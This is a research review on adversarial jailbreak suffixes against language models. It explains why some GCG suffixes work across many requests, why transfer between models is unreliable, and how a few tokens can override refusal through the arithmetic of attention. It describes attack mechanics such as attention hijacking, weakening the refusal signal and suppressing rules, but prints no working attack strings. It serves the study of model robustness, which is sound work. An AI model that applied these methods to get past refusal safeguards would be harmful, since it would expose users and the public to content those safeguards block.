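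Ball and colleagues paired each of a model's 10,000 suffixes with the 99 requests it was not optimized for. This gave 990,000 prompt-suffix pairs per model. They then used logistic regression to estimate how the three quantities relate to the probability $p$ that a suffix works on a request:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_P P + \beta_O O + (\text{pairwise products}) + u_q + v_s$$

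The terms $u_q$ and $v_s$ allow for requests that are unusually easy and suffixes that are unusually strong for reasons the other terms don't capture. They are needed because the 990,000 pairs reuse the same requests and suffixes and so are far from independent. Ball and colleagues standardized the three quantities, so each coefficient gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase.

| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
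|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |

Push is the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna. In Llama-2, its coefficient is 3.61, so one more standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by about 37 when the other quantities are at their averages. In Llama-3.2, it multiplies them by about 3. In Vicuna, the request's refusal connectivity matters more, probably because it varies more across requests than it does in the other models.

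Taken alone, refusal connectivity predicted success only in Vicuna. It became significant in Qwen and Llama-2 once the regression included push, and the definitions suggest why. Push is the difference between the refusal signal before and after the suffix, so a request with a high starting value also has further to fall. If $E = \hat{r}^{\top}x_{qs}$ is the signal that remains, then $P = C - E$ and

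$$\beta_C C + \beta_P P = (\beta_C + \beta_P)\,C - \beta_P E$$

If only the remaining signal mattered, the first term would be zero, and the coefficients for connectivity and push would be equal in size with opposite signs. The signs are opposite in all four models, but the sizes can't be compared directly because each coefficient is scaled by a different standard deviation.

In the simplest interpretation, a suffix works when it lowers the refusal signal below some threshold. Suppose the model complies whenever the signal is below 3. A request that starts at 5 then needs a reduction of more than 2, and one that starts at 8 needs a reduction of more than 5. A suffix that lowers the signal by 3 works only on the first request, while one that lowers it by 6 works on both. On this account, a universal suffix lowers the signal enough for most requests, and a vulnerable request starts close to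 the threshold. This would explain why, in the data, some suffixes work on many requests and some requests are vulnerable to many suffixes.

The three quantities and their products explain 69% of the variation in Qwen, 59% in Llama-2 and 50% in Vicuna, but only 19% in Llama-3.2. Adding the terms for particular requests and suffixes raises the figure for Llama-3.2 to 66%. Some requests and suffixes clearly differ in ways that affect the outcome in that model, but the three geometric quantities don't capture most of these differences. Successful attacks were also rare in Llama-3.2, which makes any pattern harder to estimate.

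There is limited causal evidence that a stronger refusal signal makes a request harder to jailbreak. Ball and colleagues had Vicuna rephrase each request ten times and found that versions with a stronger signal were jailbroken less often, but the correlation between signal strength and jailbreak success was only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama-3.2. Rephrasing can also change other things about a request, such as how explicit it is, so even this small effect may not come entirely from the refusal signal.

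Push is also a very immediate cause of compliance. The researchers measure it just before the reply, along a direction they selected for its effect on refusal, so it is expected to predict compliance. It helps explain why one suffix works on more requests than another, but not what allows a string to produce a large push on many requests.

### Similar requests matter surprisingly little

Ball and colleagues tested whether a suffix works best on requests that resemble the one it was optimized for. If so, a string fitted to a question about explosives might work on other questions about weapons but not on a request for a defamatory article. They measured the similarity between each suffix's original request and the new one, using both the model's own activations and a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences.

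Similar requests shared working suffixes more often, but the relationship was weak. Similarity alone explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, and almost none in Vicuna. Similarity measured from the model's own activations predicted success better than similarity measured with a separate model, especially in Qwen and Llama-2. Those activations come from the same layer as the refusal direction, so two requests may look similar there partly because the model is about equally likely to refuse them.

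This result weakens explanations based on subject matter. If a suffix mostly changed how the model processed a particular topic, it should have worked much more often on related requests than on others. A string that interferes with a refusal signal common to many requests should work across topics, which is closer to what the researchers found.

### Do suffixes share internal features?

If universal suffixes exploit the same weakness, different suffixes might activate the same features inside a model. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the sparse autoencoder features that were most active for suffixes from GCG and from BEAST, a search method that doesn't use gradients. They measured the overlap between two sets of features with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features in both sets by the number in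 either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The suffixes' feature sets had an average overlap of 0.36 with one another and 0.09 with those of random text. If each set contained 100 features, two suffixes would share about 53, while a suffix and a random text would share about 17. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that attacks converge on a common set of features.

In that argument, they leave out the overlap between two random texts, which was 0.33. By the same measure, two random texts share about 50 of 100 features. So adversarial suffixes are clearly different from random text, but hardly more alike than random texts are. The figures vary by model. GCG suffixes overlapped more than random texts in Llama-3.1-8B (0.37 against 0.28), but the two figures were equal in Gemma-2-9B and almost equal in Mistral-7B.

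The 0.36 figure also comes from comparing suffixes optimized on different models, so it is more relevant to transfer between models than to universality. And a feature can be active because the text is a jumble of rare tokens, without helping to prevent a refusal. The neurons that GCG exploited in safety classifiers are stronger evidence of a shared weakness, because the researchers used them to build new texts that worked. A similar test on chat models would check whether the features suffixes share predict universality, and whether switching those features off makes several suffixes fail.

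### One cause or several

Hijacking, dominant features and push could all describe the same process at different stages. On this view, the suffix first supplies most of what attention writes at the template tokens, and hijacking measures the size of that contribution. The contribution includes a feature or a combination of features. If these features oppose refusal, they move the model's state away from the refusal direction, and push measures that movement.

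This order makes sense of two otherwise puzzling results. We would expect a moderate correlation between hijacking and universality if a large contribution helps only when it points away from refusal. The verse suffix could strongly influence a reply's style without affecting refusal if nearly all of its influence went in other directions.

The numbered suffix may not fit this explanation as well. If it works by fixing the first word of the reply, it might lead to compliance without much hijacking or an unusually large push. It would then be universal because its format suits almost any question. Fixing the first word could also lower the refusal signal as a side effect, since the two are closely linked just before the reply. Zhao and colleagues did not measure the refusal direction, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

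The studies are also hard to compare directly. Ben-Tov and colleagues worked mainly on Gemma2, which neither of the other groups used in these experiments. Zhao and colleagues and Ball and colleagues both studied Llama-2-7B, but with different suffixes. The most useful next step would be to measure both dominance and push for the same suffixes on the same requests. If the link between hijacking and universality disappeared among suffixes with equal push, hijacking would matter because it produces the push. If the link remained, hijacking would also have to help in some other way, perhaps by keeping other information about the request from reaching the template tokens.

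A single process is currently the most plausible explanation for most GCG suffixes. Strong hijackers are more universal even among failed attacks, push predicts success in all four models that Ball and colleagues tested, and the topic of the original request matters little. These findings suggest that a universal string acts on something that many refusals share. The evidence is weakest for Llama-3.2, where push and the other two quantities leave most of the variation unexplained, and for suffixes with a strong response style, which could be universal for a different reason.

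## Why some strings transfer to other models and many do not

A universal suffix seems to act on something that many of a model's refusals share. A second model has different weights, its own refusal direction and often a different chat template, and a search on the first model doesn't account for these differences. Some suffixes still transfer, so separately trained models must have something relevant in common, but researchers have disputed since 2024 how often this happens.

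### How often strings transfer

In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimized strings on several open Vicuna and Guanaco models at once, then tried them on commercial chatbots. They reported success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude. These results led many people to believe that a string found on one model would generally work on others.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this belief on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They reran the search with three of the source-model combinations Zou and colleagues had used, and measured how much each string raised the share of harmful answers. A safety classifier judged the replies, which is stricter than checking for stock refusal phrases. The strings transferred to a few models, such as MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B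 and one version of Starling-7B.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little with GPT-4. They give these results less weight because a company can patch a closed model or filter its inputs without telling anyone. They published the study in 2025 under a milder title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, and describe the transfer there as "poor and inconsistent".

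The most resistant models had all gone through preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons of better and worse replies. The others had either learned to refuse only by imitating example replies or had no safety training. Meade and colleagues conclude that imitation teaches a model to refuse but not to withstand an attack. Their best evidence comes from training the base version of Llama-2-7B on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without an adversarial string, the resulting model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests across five test sets, compared with 1.0% for the preference-optimized Starling. Yet GCG found strings that worked on the imitation-trained model within a few steps, while Llama-2-7B-Chat was slow and difficult to attack.

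The type of training can't be the whole explanation. Qwen-2.5-3B also went through preference optimization, yet it was the easiest to attack of the four models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. The amount of safety training and the examples used in it probably matter too.

Strings optimized on the preference-optimized models didn't transfer reliably either, even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. This is limited evidence against transfer, because many of these strings barely worked on the models they were optimized on. The three strings optimized on Llama-2-13B, for example, raised its share of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. Meade and colleagues therefore claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable strings for such models, not that none exist.

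More recent results vary widely. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, optimized text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and tested each suffix on 14 others without any image. A single suffix's success rate ranged from 0% on some models to 100% on others. The high rates tended to occur when the target contained a language model from the same family as the source, so they partly reflect transfer between related models. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that suffixes from Mistral-7B never succeeded on Gemma, which belongs to a different family. Strings from small open models also failed on GPT-5 in the agent tests of Hofer and colleagues.

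These figures also depend on the judge, and *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) notes that weaker judges overestimate transfer. Some of the decline since 2023 may therefore come from better measurement. On present evidence, transfer is real but unreliable, and it is least common from an open model to an unrelated, well-defended one, which is the case where it would matter most.

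### Five explanations and their predictions

There are several accounts of why a string transfers or fails to, and they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The target is weaker | Strings go from resistant models to vulnerable ones more often than the other way |
| The models have similar representations | Transfer increases with similarity, even if researchers measure similarity on harmless prompts |
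| One model learned from the other, or both from the same data | A student's strings work better on its teacher than on equally resistant models |
| The models share non-robust features | Strings from different models exploit the same features |
| The string has overfitted its source | Transfer falls when the target splits text, formats chats or begins replies differently |

More than one can be true, since the first four concern what makes transfer possible and the last concerns what prevents it.

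### Weaker targets and stronger strings

Ball and colleagues tested how adversarial suffixes transfer between Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Suffixes optimized on Llama worked on Qwen far more often than suffixes optimized on Qwen worked on Llama. The researchers describe Llama as the more aligned of the two, and even the suffixes optimized on Llama rarely worked on it.

For each direction, the researchers took one suffix per source request and paired it with 99 other requests, which gave 9,900 pairs. They then ran the same kind of regression they had used within each model.

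| | Llama 3.2 to Qwen | Qwen to Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.26 | −1.64 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 1.34 | −0.99 (not significant) |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.53 | 1.59 (not significant) |
| Variation explained by these quantities and their products | 35% | 4% |

For suffixes transferred from Llama to Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8, with the other quantities at their averages. Requests that activated refusal more strongly were harder to jailbreak, as they were with Qwen's own suffixes. An imported suffix therefore seems to work on Qwen in much the same way as one optimized there. But the geometry explained only about half as much of the variation as it did within Qwen (35% against 69%), so something else also affects whether a suffix transfers.

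We can learn almost nothing about the mechanism from the column for the other direction, because there were so few successes that the regression had little variation to explain. Even the negative coefficient for push is probably noise, so it isn't evidence that push doesn't matter in Llama.

The asymmetry fits the prediction that a weaker target needs a smaller push. If a threshold separates vulnerable requests from resistant ones, it might also differ between models, so that the same push is enough for Qwen but not for Llama.

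Another possible explanation for this result is that Llama's successful suffixes may simply be stronger, because a suffix that succeeds on a resistant model has already passed a harder test. Separating the two explanations would require trying both sets of suffixes on a third model. *Snare* (2026) comes close to doing this. It took suffixes from three open models, and those from Llama-3-8B transferred best to models with other architectures. This favours the explanation that Llama's suffixes are stronger, though one good source out of three doesn't establish that resistance was the reason.

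A source model's resistance to jailbreaks shouldn't help a string transfer if the string has no refusal to overcome. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that strings that make models reason at greater length can also transfer to commercial models, and that Qwen was a better source for them than Llama. The best source model may therefore depend on what the string is meant to do.

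Meade and colleagues found broader support for the weaker-target account. Strings from 21 combinations of source models barely transferred to Llama-2-7B or Starling-7B, but transferred a good deal to several models trained only by imitation. Yet a low threshold can't explain why a string optimized on Llama pushes Qwen away from refusal at all. A random string doesn't do that reliably in any model, so the two models must respond to some of the same properties of the text.

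### Similar representations

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* proposes that jailbreaks transfer because models represent text in similar ways. Across 20 open models and 33 kinds of jailbreak, transfer was more likely when the jailbreak worked strongly on the source model and when the source and target models had similar representations. The researchers measured this similarity using only harmless prompts.

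Activations from different models can't be compared directly, because the vectors may have different lengths and their coordinates have no common meaning. The researchers therefore compare which prompts lie close together in each model. In the standard form of such a measure, $\mathcal{N}_k^{A}(i)$ is the set of the $k$ prompts whose activations in model $A$ are nearest to those of prompt $i$, and the similarity of models $A$ and $B$ over $N$ prompts is

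$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\big|\mathcal{N}_k^{A}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{B}(i)\big|}{k}$$

If both models place a question about bread near the same ten other questions, the overlap for that prompt is 1. If only three of the ten match, it is 0.3. Pairs of models rarely scored above 0.5.

The evidence for the correlation with transfer comes mostly from readable jailbreaks, such as instructions to play a character. These transferred far more often than ciphers, which hide the request in a code. The researchers suggest that ordinary language draws on representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of one model. They don't apply this contrast to GCG strings, but it gives some reason to doubt that those strings will transfer well. Most GCG strings look more like a cipher than a story, and a search that rewards only success on the source model doesn't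 favor properties that other models share.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, the researchers made models more similar through distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's replies. The teachers answered only harmless instructions, and the training data also included the students' own refusals to preserve their existing safeguards. Similarity rose most between a Gemma-2 teacher and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 student, from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two pairs of models, it rose by between 0.10 and 0.12.

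After distillation, the existing jailbreaks transferred better from student to teacher, especially those that worked strongly on the student. GCG suffixes optimized on the distilled students also transferred better than those optimized on the same students before distillation, in every comparison. Because the teacher hadn't changed, this second result shows that a source model's relation to its target affects how well optimized strings transfer.

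It's less certain that similar representations were the cause. Distillation also brings the student's wording closer to the teacher's, so a search on the student may target replies that the teacher is more likely to give. The researchers compared each original student with the best checkpoint from its distillation run, so selection may account for some of the gain. During training, similarity jumped early and then levelled off, but transfer didn't closely follow that pattern. The researchers attribute this mismatch to measuring similarity in only one layer, an explanation that is reasonable but untested.

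The 2025 preprint of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* claims that greater similarity "causally increases" transfer. The abstract for the ICLR conference version replaces "causally" with "systematically", apparently out of caution.

### Similar behaviour with different internals

Gupta and colleagues offer what looks like a rival account. They argue that text attacks transfer because models trained on similar data learn to give similar outputs for similar inputs, even when their internal representations differ. Their simplest case has two networks that compute exactly the same function. The first turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and reads off its output with a vector $w$. The second uses the same representation transformed by an invertible matrix $Q$, with a readout that compensates for the change:

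$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x), \qquad \tilde{f}(x) = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

Any change to the input has the same effect on both networks, so a text attack transfers perfectly. If an attacker instead adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the representation, the first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. These changes are equal only if $Q$ preserves the product of $\delta$ with $w$.

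If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection in $H$ dimensions, and $\delta$ is the most damaging vector of its size for the first network, the effect on the second network is as likely to be in the wrong direction as in the right one. Its average size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the effect on the first network. With 4,096 dimensions, which is common for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that is roughly 1.2%.

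The researchers tested the second half of this argument on eight language models. They optimized prefixes made of free vectors and moved them between models whose vectors had the same length. The prefixes worked to varying degrees on the model they were optimized on, but almost never on another model, except where the two models' representations were closely aligned. The free-vector suffixes of Zhao and colleagues would presumably be just as hard to transfer.

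The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "similar representations" means something different in each. Rotating all of a model's activations does not change the distances between them, so each prompt keeps the same neighbours. Two networks that differ only by a rotation would therefore score a perfect 1 on the neighbour measure. Text attacks would transfer between them, as both accounts predict, but a vector copied from one to the other would almost certainly fail.

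The behavioural account is weakest when it moves from identical functions to real models. Two models that respond alike to ordinary text can still respond differently to a string of code fragments and stray symbols, because neither was trained to give a particular response to it. The imitation model of Meade and colleagues, for example, copied Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals almost perfectly but responded quite differently to optimized strings.

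### Teachers, students and shared data

Zou and colleagues found that their strings worked much better on OpenAI's models than on Claude. They suggested that Vicuna, one of the models they used to optimize the strings, might have acquired some of ChatGPT's weaknesses along with its style because it was trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

This explanation is plausible, but the 2023 results barely test it. Claude may have been more resistant to attacks in general, which would produce the same gap. The 66% success rate on PaLM-2 also needs another explanation, since Vicuna wasn't trained on that model's replies. And if training on replies from OpenAI's models were enough for strings to transfer to them, it is a little surprising that Meade and colleagues found so much less transfer to GPT-4 than to GPT-3.5.

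The distillation experiment is a better test because it compares the same student before and after it learns from a fixed teacher. After distillation, both readable jailbreaks and GCG suffixes transferred better from the student to the teacher, as the Vicuna hypothesis predicts. This happened even when the student trained only on harmless replies, so the increase doesn't depend on copying the teacher's answers to harmful requests.

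Distilling Llama-3-8B into a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family had almost no effect on how similar their representations were. This is probably because developers often already train a family's smaller models on the same data as the larger ones or on a larger model's output. Transfer failed between the two sizes of Llama-2, even though this similarity should make transfer within a family easy. The most likely reason is again that those strings were too weak on their source model for similarity to help.

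### Shared non-robust features

The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described in image classifiers could also explain transfer. Two classifiers trained on the same pictures tend to learn the same features, so an image altered to exploit a shared feature fools both. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* lists other possible explanations from research on image classifiers, including how complex the models are and how similar their gradients are.

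Gupta and colleagues' image experiment is consistent with the feature account. They trained ten classifiers on the same pictures with the same architecture, changing only the random starting point. Alterations to the image worked almost as well on classifiers left out of the search as on those used in it. Alterations to internal layers mostly didn't transfer, except occasionally from the first layer, where the networks may not have diverged as much. But the result doesn't identify the features, and the behavioural account also predicts it.

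There is little evidence that strings transfer between language models because the models share features. Researchers built readable texts from exploited neurons in small safety classifiers, and these texts transferred to larger classifiers, as they should if the classifiers share features. In chat models, the sparse features active for suffixes from different sources overlapped barely more than those active for random texts. That comparison counts every active feature, so it could have missed a small shared set that causes the transfer. Nobody has yet found a feature that a string exploits in one chat model, located its counterpart in another, and shown that switching off the counterpart stops the transfer.

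Such an experiment would also help separate this explanation from the one based on similar representations. The distillation results fit both, since a student model that imitates its teacher could pick up the teacher's non-robust features as well as its general way of organizing text. But non-robust features might hardly affect how a model arranges harmless prompts. If so, two models could have a low similarity score and still be vulnerable to the same string.

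### How a string overfits its source

GCG selects strings only for their effect on the source model, so a string can depend on peculiarities of that model and fail on models that lack them. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* cites a 2025 study by R. Lin and colleagues that attributes failed transfers to this kind of dependence.

A string can overfit to the wording of the target reply. The search makes a particular opening likely, and it can fit words precisely. In a separate test on Vicuna, Zou and colleagues got the model to reproduce 88 of 100 harmful texts exactly. Another model may tend to start a helpful answer differently. A string that makes "Sure, here is" a hundred times more likely on the source model could then do little to raise the probability of the openings the second model would use.

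Gupta and colleagues found that transfer doesn't always depend on the exact words. Some of their successful suffixes produced replies in the style of the target text, beginning with "Sure". Others produced very harmful replies that didn't resemble it. The second kind of suffix must do something more general than promote one phrase, perhaps by weakening refusal itself, so it might transfer better. The researchers didn't compare how well the two groups transferred.

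A string can also transfer poorly because it was fitted too closely to one request. *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (2024) found that strings optimized on many requests at once transferred from Vicuna to Mistral much more often than strings optimized on one. Its judge only checked for refusal phrases, so both kinds of string probably succeeded less often than the paper reports. The difference is still informative, because a string that has to work on many requests can't depend on the details of any one.

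Differences between tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens, can also hinder transfer. A suffix is optimized as a sequence of tokens but passed to another model as text, which that model's tokenizer may split differently. One token on the source model could become three on the target. Cherepanova and Zou's optimized prompts broke easily when changed, so a new split could be very damaging, though jailbreak suffixes may tolerate more change.

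Models from different families can read the same text, but they often split it into different tokens. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the later version of Gupta and colleagues' paper, contrasts text, which enters through "a shared, discrete tokenizer", with images, which each vision-language model converts in its own way. That description of text holds for models built on the same language model, but Meade and colleagues couldn't combine Gemma or Starling with Llama-2 in one search because the tokenizers didn't match.

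The chat template may matter even more, since a suffix affects the reply mainly through the template tokens. Model families use templates with different tokens and different lengths. A suffix that dominates what one model's template tokens take in has been fitted to the attention queries those tokens produce, and another template will produce different queries.

The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 use the same tokenizer and template, but strings still didn't transfer between them, so transfer can fail without a mismatch in either. We don't know whether mismatches are a common cause of failure, because most pairs of models with different tokenizers also differ in training data, size and safety training. Researchers could test the effect of templates by training two copies of one base model on identical data with different templates, then comparing transfer between them with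 transfer between two copies that share a template.

### Models built from a common base

Some of the clearest evidence about shared weaknesses comes from models derived from the same base model. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a pretrained model's deeper representations predict fairly well which jailbreaks will transfer to its fine-tuned descendants. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) finds that a single suffix can work across many models merged from fine-tuned versions of one base, even if each version was safe by itself, and traces the weakness to the base.

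These results support the view that a vulnerability can survive ordinary further training. Fine-tuning a model to write code or solve maths problems is not aimed at changing whatever a suffix exploits. Models related by fine-tuning also share a tokenizer, and often a template, so overfitting a suffix to either reduces transfer less.

A common base doesn't guarantee transfer if later training targets the weakness. *Snare* added small sets of trained weights, called adapters, to three families of models as a defence against suffix attacks. Suffixes that worked well on a base model had almost no success on the version with the adapter. Suffixes optimized on the adapted version consistently failed there, though they sometimes had a limited effect on the base model. The defence changed only a small part of each model, so two nearly identical models can still differ in the part a suffix depends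 on.

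## Theoretical accounts of a few tokens overriding instructions

A suffix of about 20 tokens can outweigh a longer request and the effects of safety training. Some theories explain this through the arithmetic of attention, some treat the prompt as evidence about what kind of text should come next, and some borrow from logic, control theory or physics. All simplify the model heavily, and few include a direct test on a jailbreak suffix.

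### The arithmetic of one attention head

An attention head gives each token it can draw on a score $z_j$, which measures how well the token's key matches the current query. It then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$A_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Suppose the head's output at the last template token is $o$ without a suffix. Adding suffix tokens $S$ to the other tokens $C$ changes the output to

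$$o' = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\,u, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_{s \in S} e^{z_s}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c} + \sum_{s \in S} e^{z_s}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the suffix's share of the attention and $u$ is the weighted average of the vectors that the head takes from the suffix. The new output is therefore a mixture of the old output and the suffix's contribution.

If a request has 30 tokens, each with a score of 0, and we ignore the template, each request token contributes $e^0 = 1$, for a total of 30. The table shows what happens when 20 suffix tokens all have the same score.

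| Score of each suffix token | Total for the suffix | Suffix's share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40% |
| 1 | 54 | 64% |
| 2 | 148 | 83% |
| 3.35 | 570 | 95% |
| 5 | 2,968 | 99% |

At a score of 3.35, each suffix token counts for $e^{3.35} \approx 28.5$, so twenty of them count for about 570 out of 600, or 95%.

Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a longer prompt offers little protection. To take the same 95% share of attention from a 300-token request, the suffix tokens would each need a score of about 5.65, only 2.3 more than for the 30-token request. A single token could take 95% of the attention from the original 30 tokens if it scored about 6.35.

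The loss of attention to other tokens can weaken refusal even if the suffix contributes nothing. Suppose an attention head added 8 to the refusal signal before the suffix was appended. If the suffix then took 95% of the head's attention, only 0.4 would remain. If the suffix's vectors also pointed away from refusal with a strength of 2, the head would contribute $0.4 - 0.95 \times 2 = -1.5$.

This example leaves out a lot. The share $\alpha$ doesn't measure the length or direction of the vectors that the head takes from the suffix. A model also has many heads, each with its own learned matrices, and the same 20 tokens have to work on enough of them at once. Both the queries and the suffix's vectors change across layers. Real tokens can't have arbitrary scores, because the search has to choose from a fixed vocabulary and the model limits how large a score can get by rescaling its vectors before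 each attention layer.

The formula is exact for any softmax head whose other scores stay the same. Hu and colleagues found that in Gemma2-9B the request kept about 0.3 of its usual weight in the median head, which under this formula would correspond to a suffix share of about 70%. The formula can't explain why a particular string gets such high scores.

### What a learned prefix cannot do

The same algebra also limits what added tokens can do. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) used it in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* to study prefix-tuning, which adapts a model without changing its weights. Prefix-tuning places extra positions before the text and learns vectors for them in every layer, instead of adding real tokens.

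If a prefix takes a share $\alpha$ of the attention, every other token's weight shrinks by the same factor, $1-\alpha$, so the prefix can't change relative attention among the content tokens within that layer. It can only scale down the attention head's original output and add a vector of its own. With a one-position prefix, that vector always points in the same direction, and the text affects only its size. A longer prefix allows more directions, but the researchers found that the spread of attention over the positions of real prefixes hardly varied with the input. They suspect that attracting attention and pushing the output the right way are competing demands on each prefix vector.

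Petrov and colleagues illustrated the limit with a tiny transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. After they retrained all its weights, it sorted in descending order with 85% accuracy. With prefix-tuning instead, its accuracy was 0%, because it still looked for the smallest numbers first.

A prefix was much better at selecting something the model could already do. The researchers trained another small model on four tasks without indicating which one to perform, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A suitable prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a larger version, a prefix could also combine two familiar tasks, sorting the numbers and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. The prefix failed on an unfamiliar counting task, but a small change to the weights, with exactly as many adjustable numbers as the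 prefix, reached 92% accuracy on it.

Petrov and colleagues therefore take the success of adversarial prompts as a sign that current safety training masks undesirable skills instead of removing them. This is plausible, since a suffix of 20 tokens could hardly teach a model how to write malware. But they did not test this on any safety-trained model, and they acknowledge that most of their experiments use toy problems.

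*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the idea that a prefix leaves attention unchanged. In its experiments, prefix-tuning changed attention patterns significantly, and longer prefixes changed them more. The two results are probably compatible. A prefix that takes 80% of the attention changes the overall pattern a great deal, even if the content tokens share the remaining 20% in the same proportions as before. The limit also applies only within a single layer. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so a shift in one layer can change relative attention in the layers above it.

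### A suffix made of real tokens

Petrov and colleagues say their result holds for learned vectors placed after the text if those vectors are fixed in every layer. It doesn't necessarily hold for a suffix made of real tokens, because the vectors of real tokens depend on the text before them.

In the first layer, the limit applies almost exactly to a jailbreak suffix. The template, request and suffix tokens all start from the same learned embeddings as usual. The suffix receives a share of the attention and adds a contribution that doesn't depend on the request's content. The limit is inexact only because the suffix moves the template further from the request, which can slightly change the attention scores.

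From the second layer on, two things change. The template tokens now carry information from the suffix, so their queries are different, and a head can divide its remaining attention among the request's tokens in new proportions. The suffix tokens have also drawn on the request, so the direction of their contribution can vary with it. The output then has the form

$$o' = (1-\alpha)\sum_{j \in C} A'_j\, v_j \;+\; \alpha\, u(q)$$

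where $A'_j$ are the new proportions, $v_j$ are the vectors the head takes from the other tokens, and $u(q)$ is a suffix contribution that depends on the request $q$.

Unlike a prefix, a suffix can adapt to the request it follows, but it can't alter the request's vectors as a prefix can. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether suffixes are more powerful overall. For jailbreaks, the limit mainly rules out the simple account that the suffix adds one fixed vector at every layer. A universal suffix may come close to doing that, but the algebra doesn't require it to.

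### Rule-following in a small transformer

*Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2024) treats instructions as if-then rules and models how a suffix could make a transformer break them.

In one of their examples, from the game Minecraft, a sheep gives you wool, wool gives you string, a log gives you a stick, and string and a stick together give you a fishing rod. If you start with a sheep and a log, you get wool and a stick in the first step, string in the second and a fishing rod in the third. Each correct reasoning step keeps the facts already known, applies every rule whose conditions are met, and adds only facts that a rule supports. Xue and colleagues prove that any sequence of steps with these three properties is the correct one, so every mistake violates at least one of them.

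They then construct a transformer with one layer and one attention head that reasons this way. It represents the known facts as a vector $s_t$ with a 1 for each fact and a 0 for everything else. Each rule has a vector $a$ for its conditions and a vector $b$ for its conclusion. Attention finds the rules whose conditions are met and, to a close approximation, adds their conclusions to the facts:

$$\tilde{s}_{t+1} = s_t + \sum_{(a,b)\,:\,a \subseteq s_t} b$$

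The MLP then turns each entry back into a 0 or a 1. The construction works up to a fixed prompt length.

An adversarial suffix can exploit this addition. If the wool rule adds 1 to the entry for string, a suffix that adds −1 to the same entry cancels it, and the model never infers that string can be made. Large negative numbers can also erase a known fact, and a vector with large positive and negative entries can force an arbitrary conclusion. The researchers call these attacks rule suppression, fact amnesia and state coercion, respectively.

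To see whether this applied beyond their own construction, they trained small transformers on the same reasoning task, then tested their constructed suffixes on these models and searched for other suffixes from scratch. They also used GCG on GPT-2 models trained on Minecraft recipes written in English.

| Attack | Constructed suffix, small trained models | Searched suffix, small trained models | GCG suffix, GPT-2 |
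|---|---|---|---|
| Fact amnesia | Mostly worked | 99–100% | 14–21% |
| Rule suppression | Mostly worked | 100% | 11–29% |
| State coercion | Failed | 57–77% | 100% |

The constructed attacks often needed several copies of the suffix's main part. The suffixes found by search resembled the constructed ones in some ways. For fact amnesia, their entries for the targeted facts were about five to eight times as large as their other entries. For state coercion, their entries were much larger than those of the prompt.

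The constructed suffix suppresses a rule by cancelling its conclusion while leaving the rule active, but the searched suffixes drew attention away from the rule. Its attention weight fell from 0.25–0.29 to 0.13–0.18. Xue and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the attention matrices, some added vector always gets a higher score than the targeted rule. Softmax then lowers the rule's weight, as in the one-head example. A suffix might likewise cancel the refusal signal or keep the model from writing it.

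The order of difficulty is reversed in GPT-2, where state coercion always worked. This may be because forcing a stated conclusion is close to what GCG already does, while the other two attacks counted as successful only if the model got the rest of its reasoning right. When success required only that the targeted steps be missing, fact amnesia worked in 37% to 45% of cases and rule suppression in 21% to 46%.

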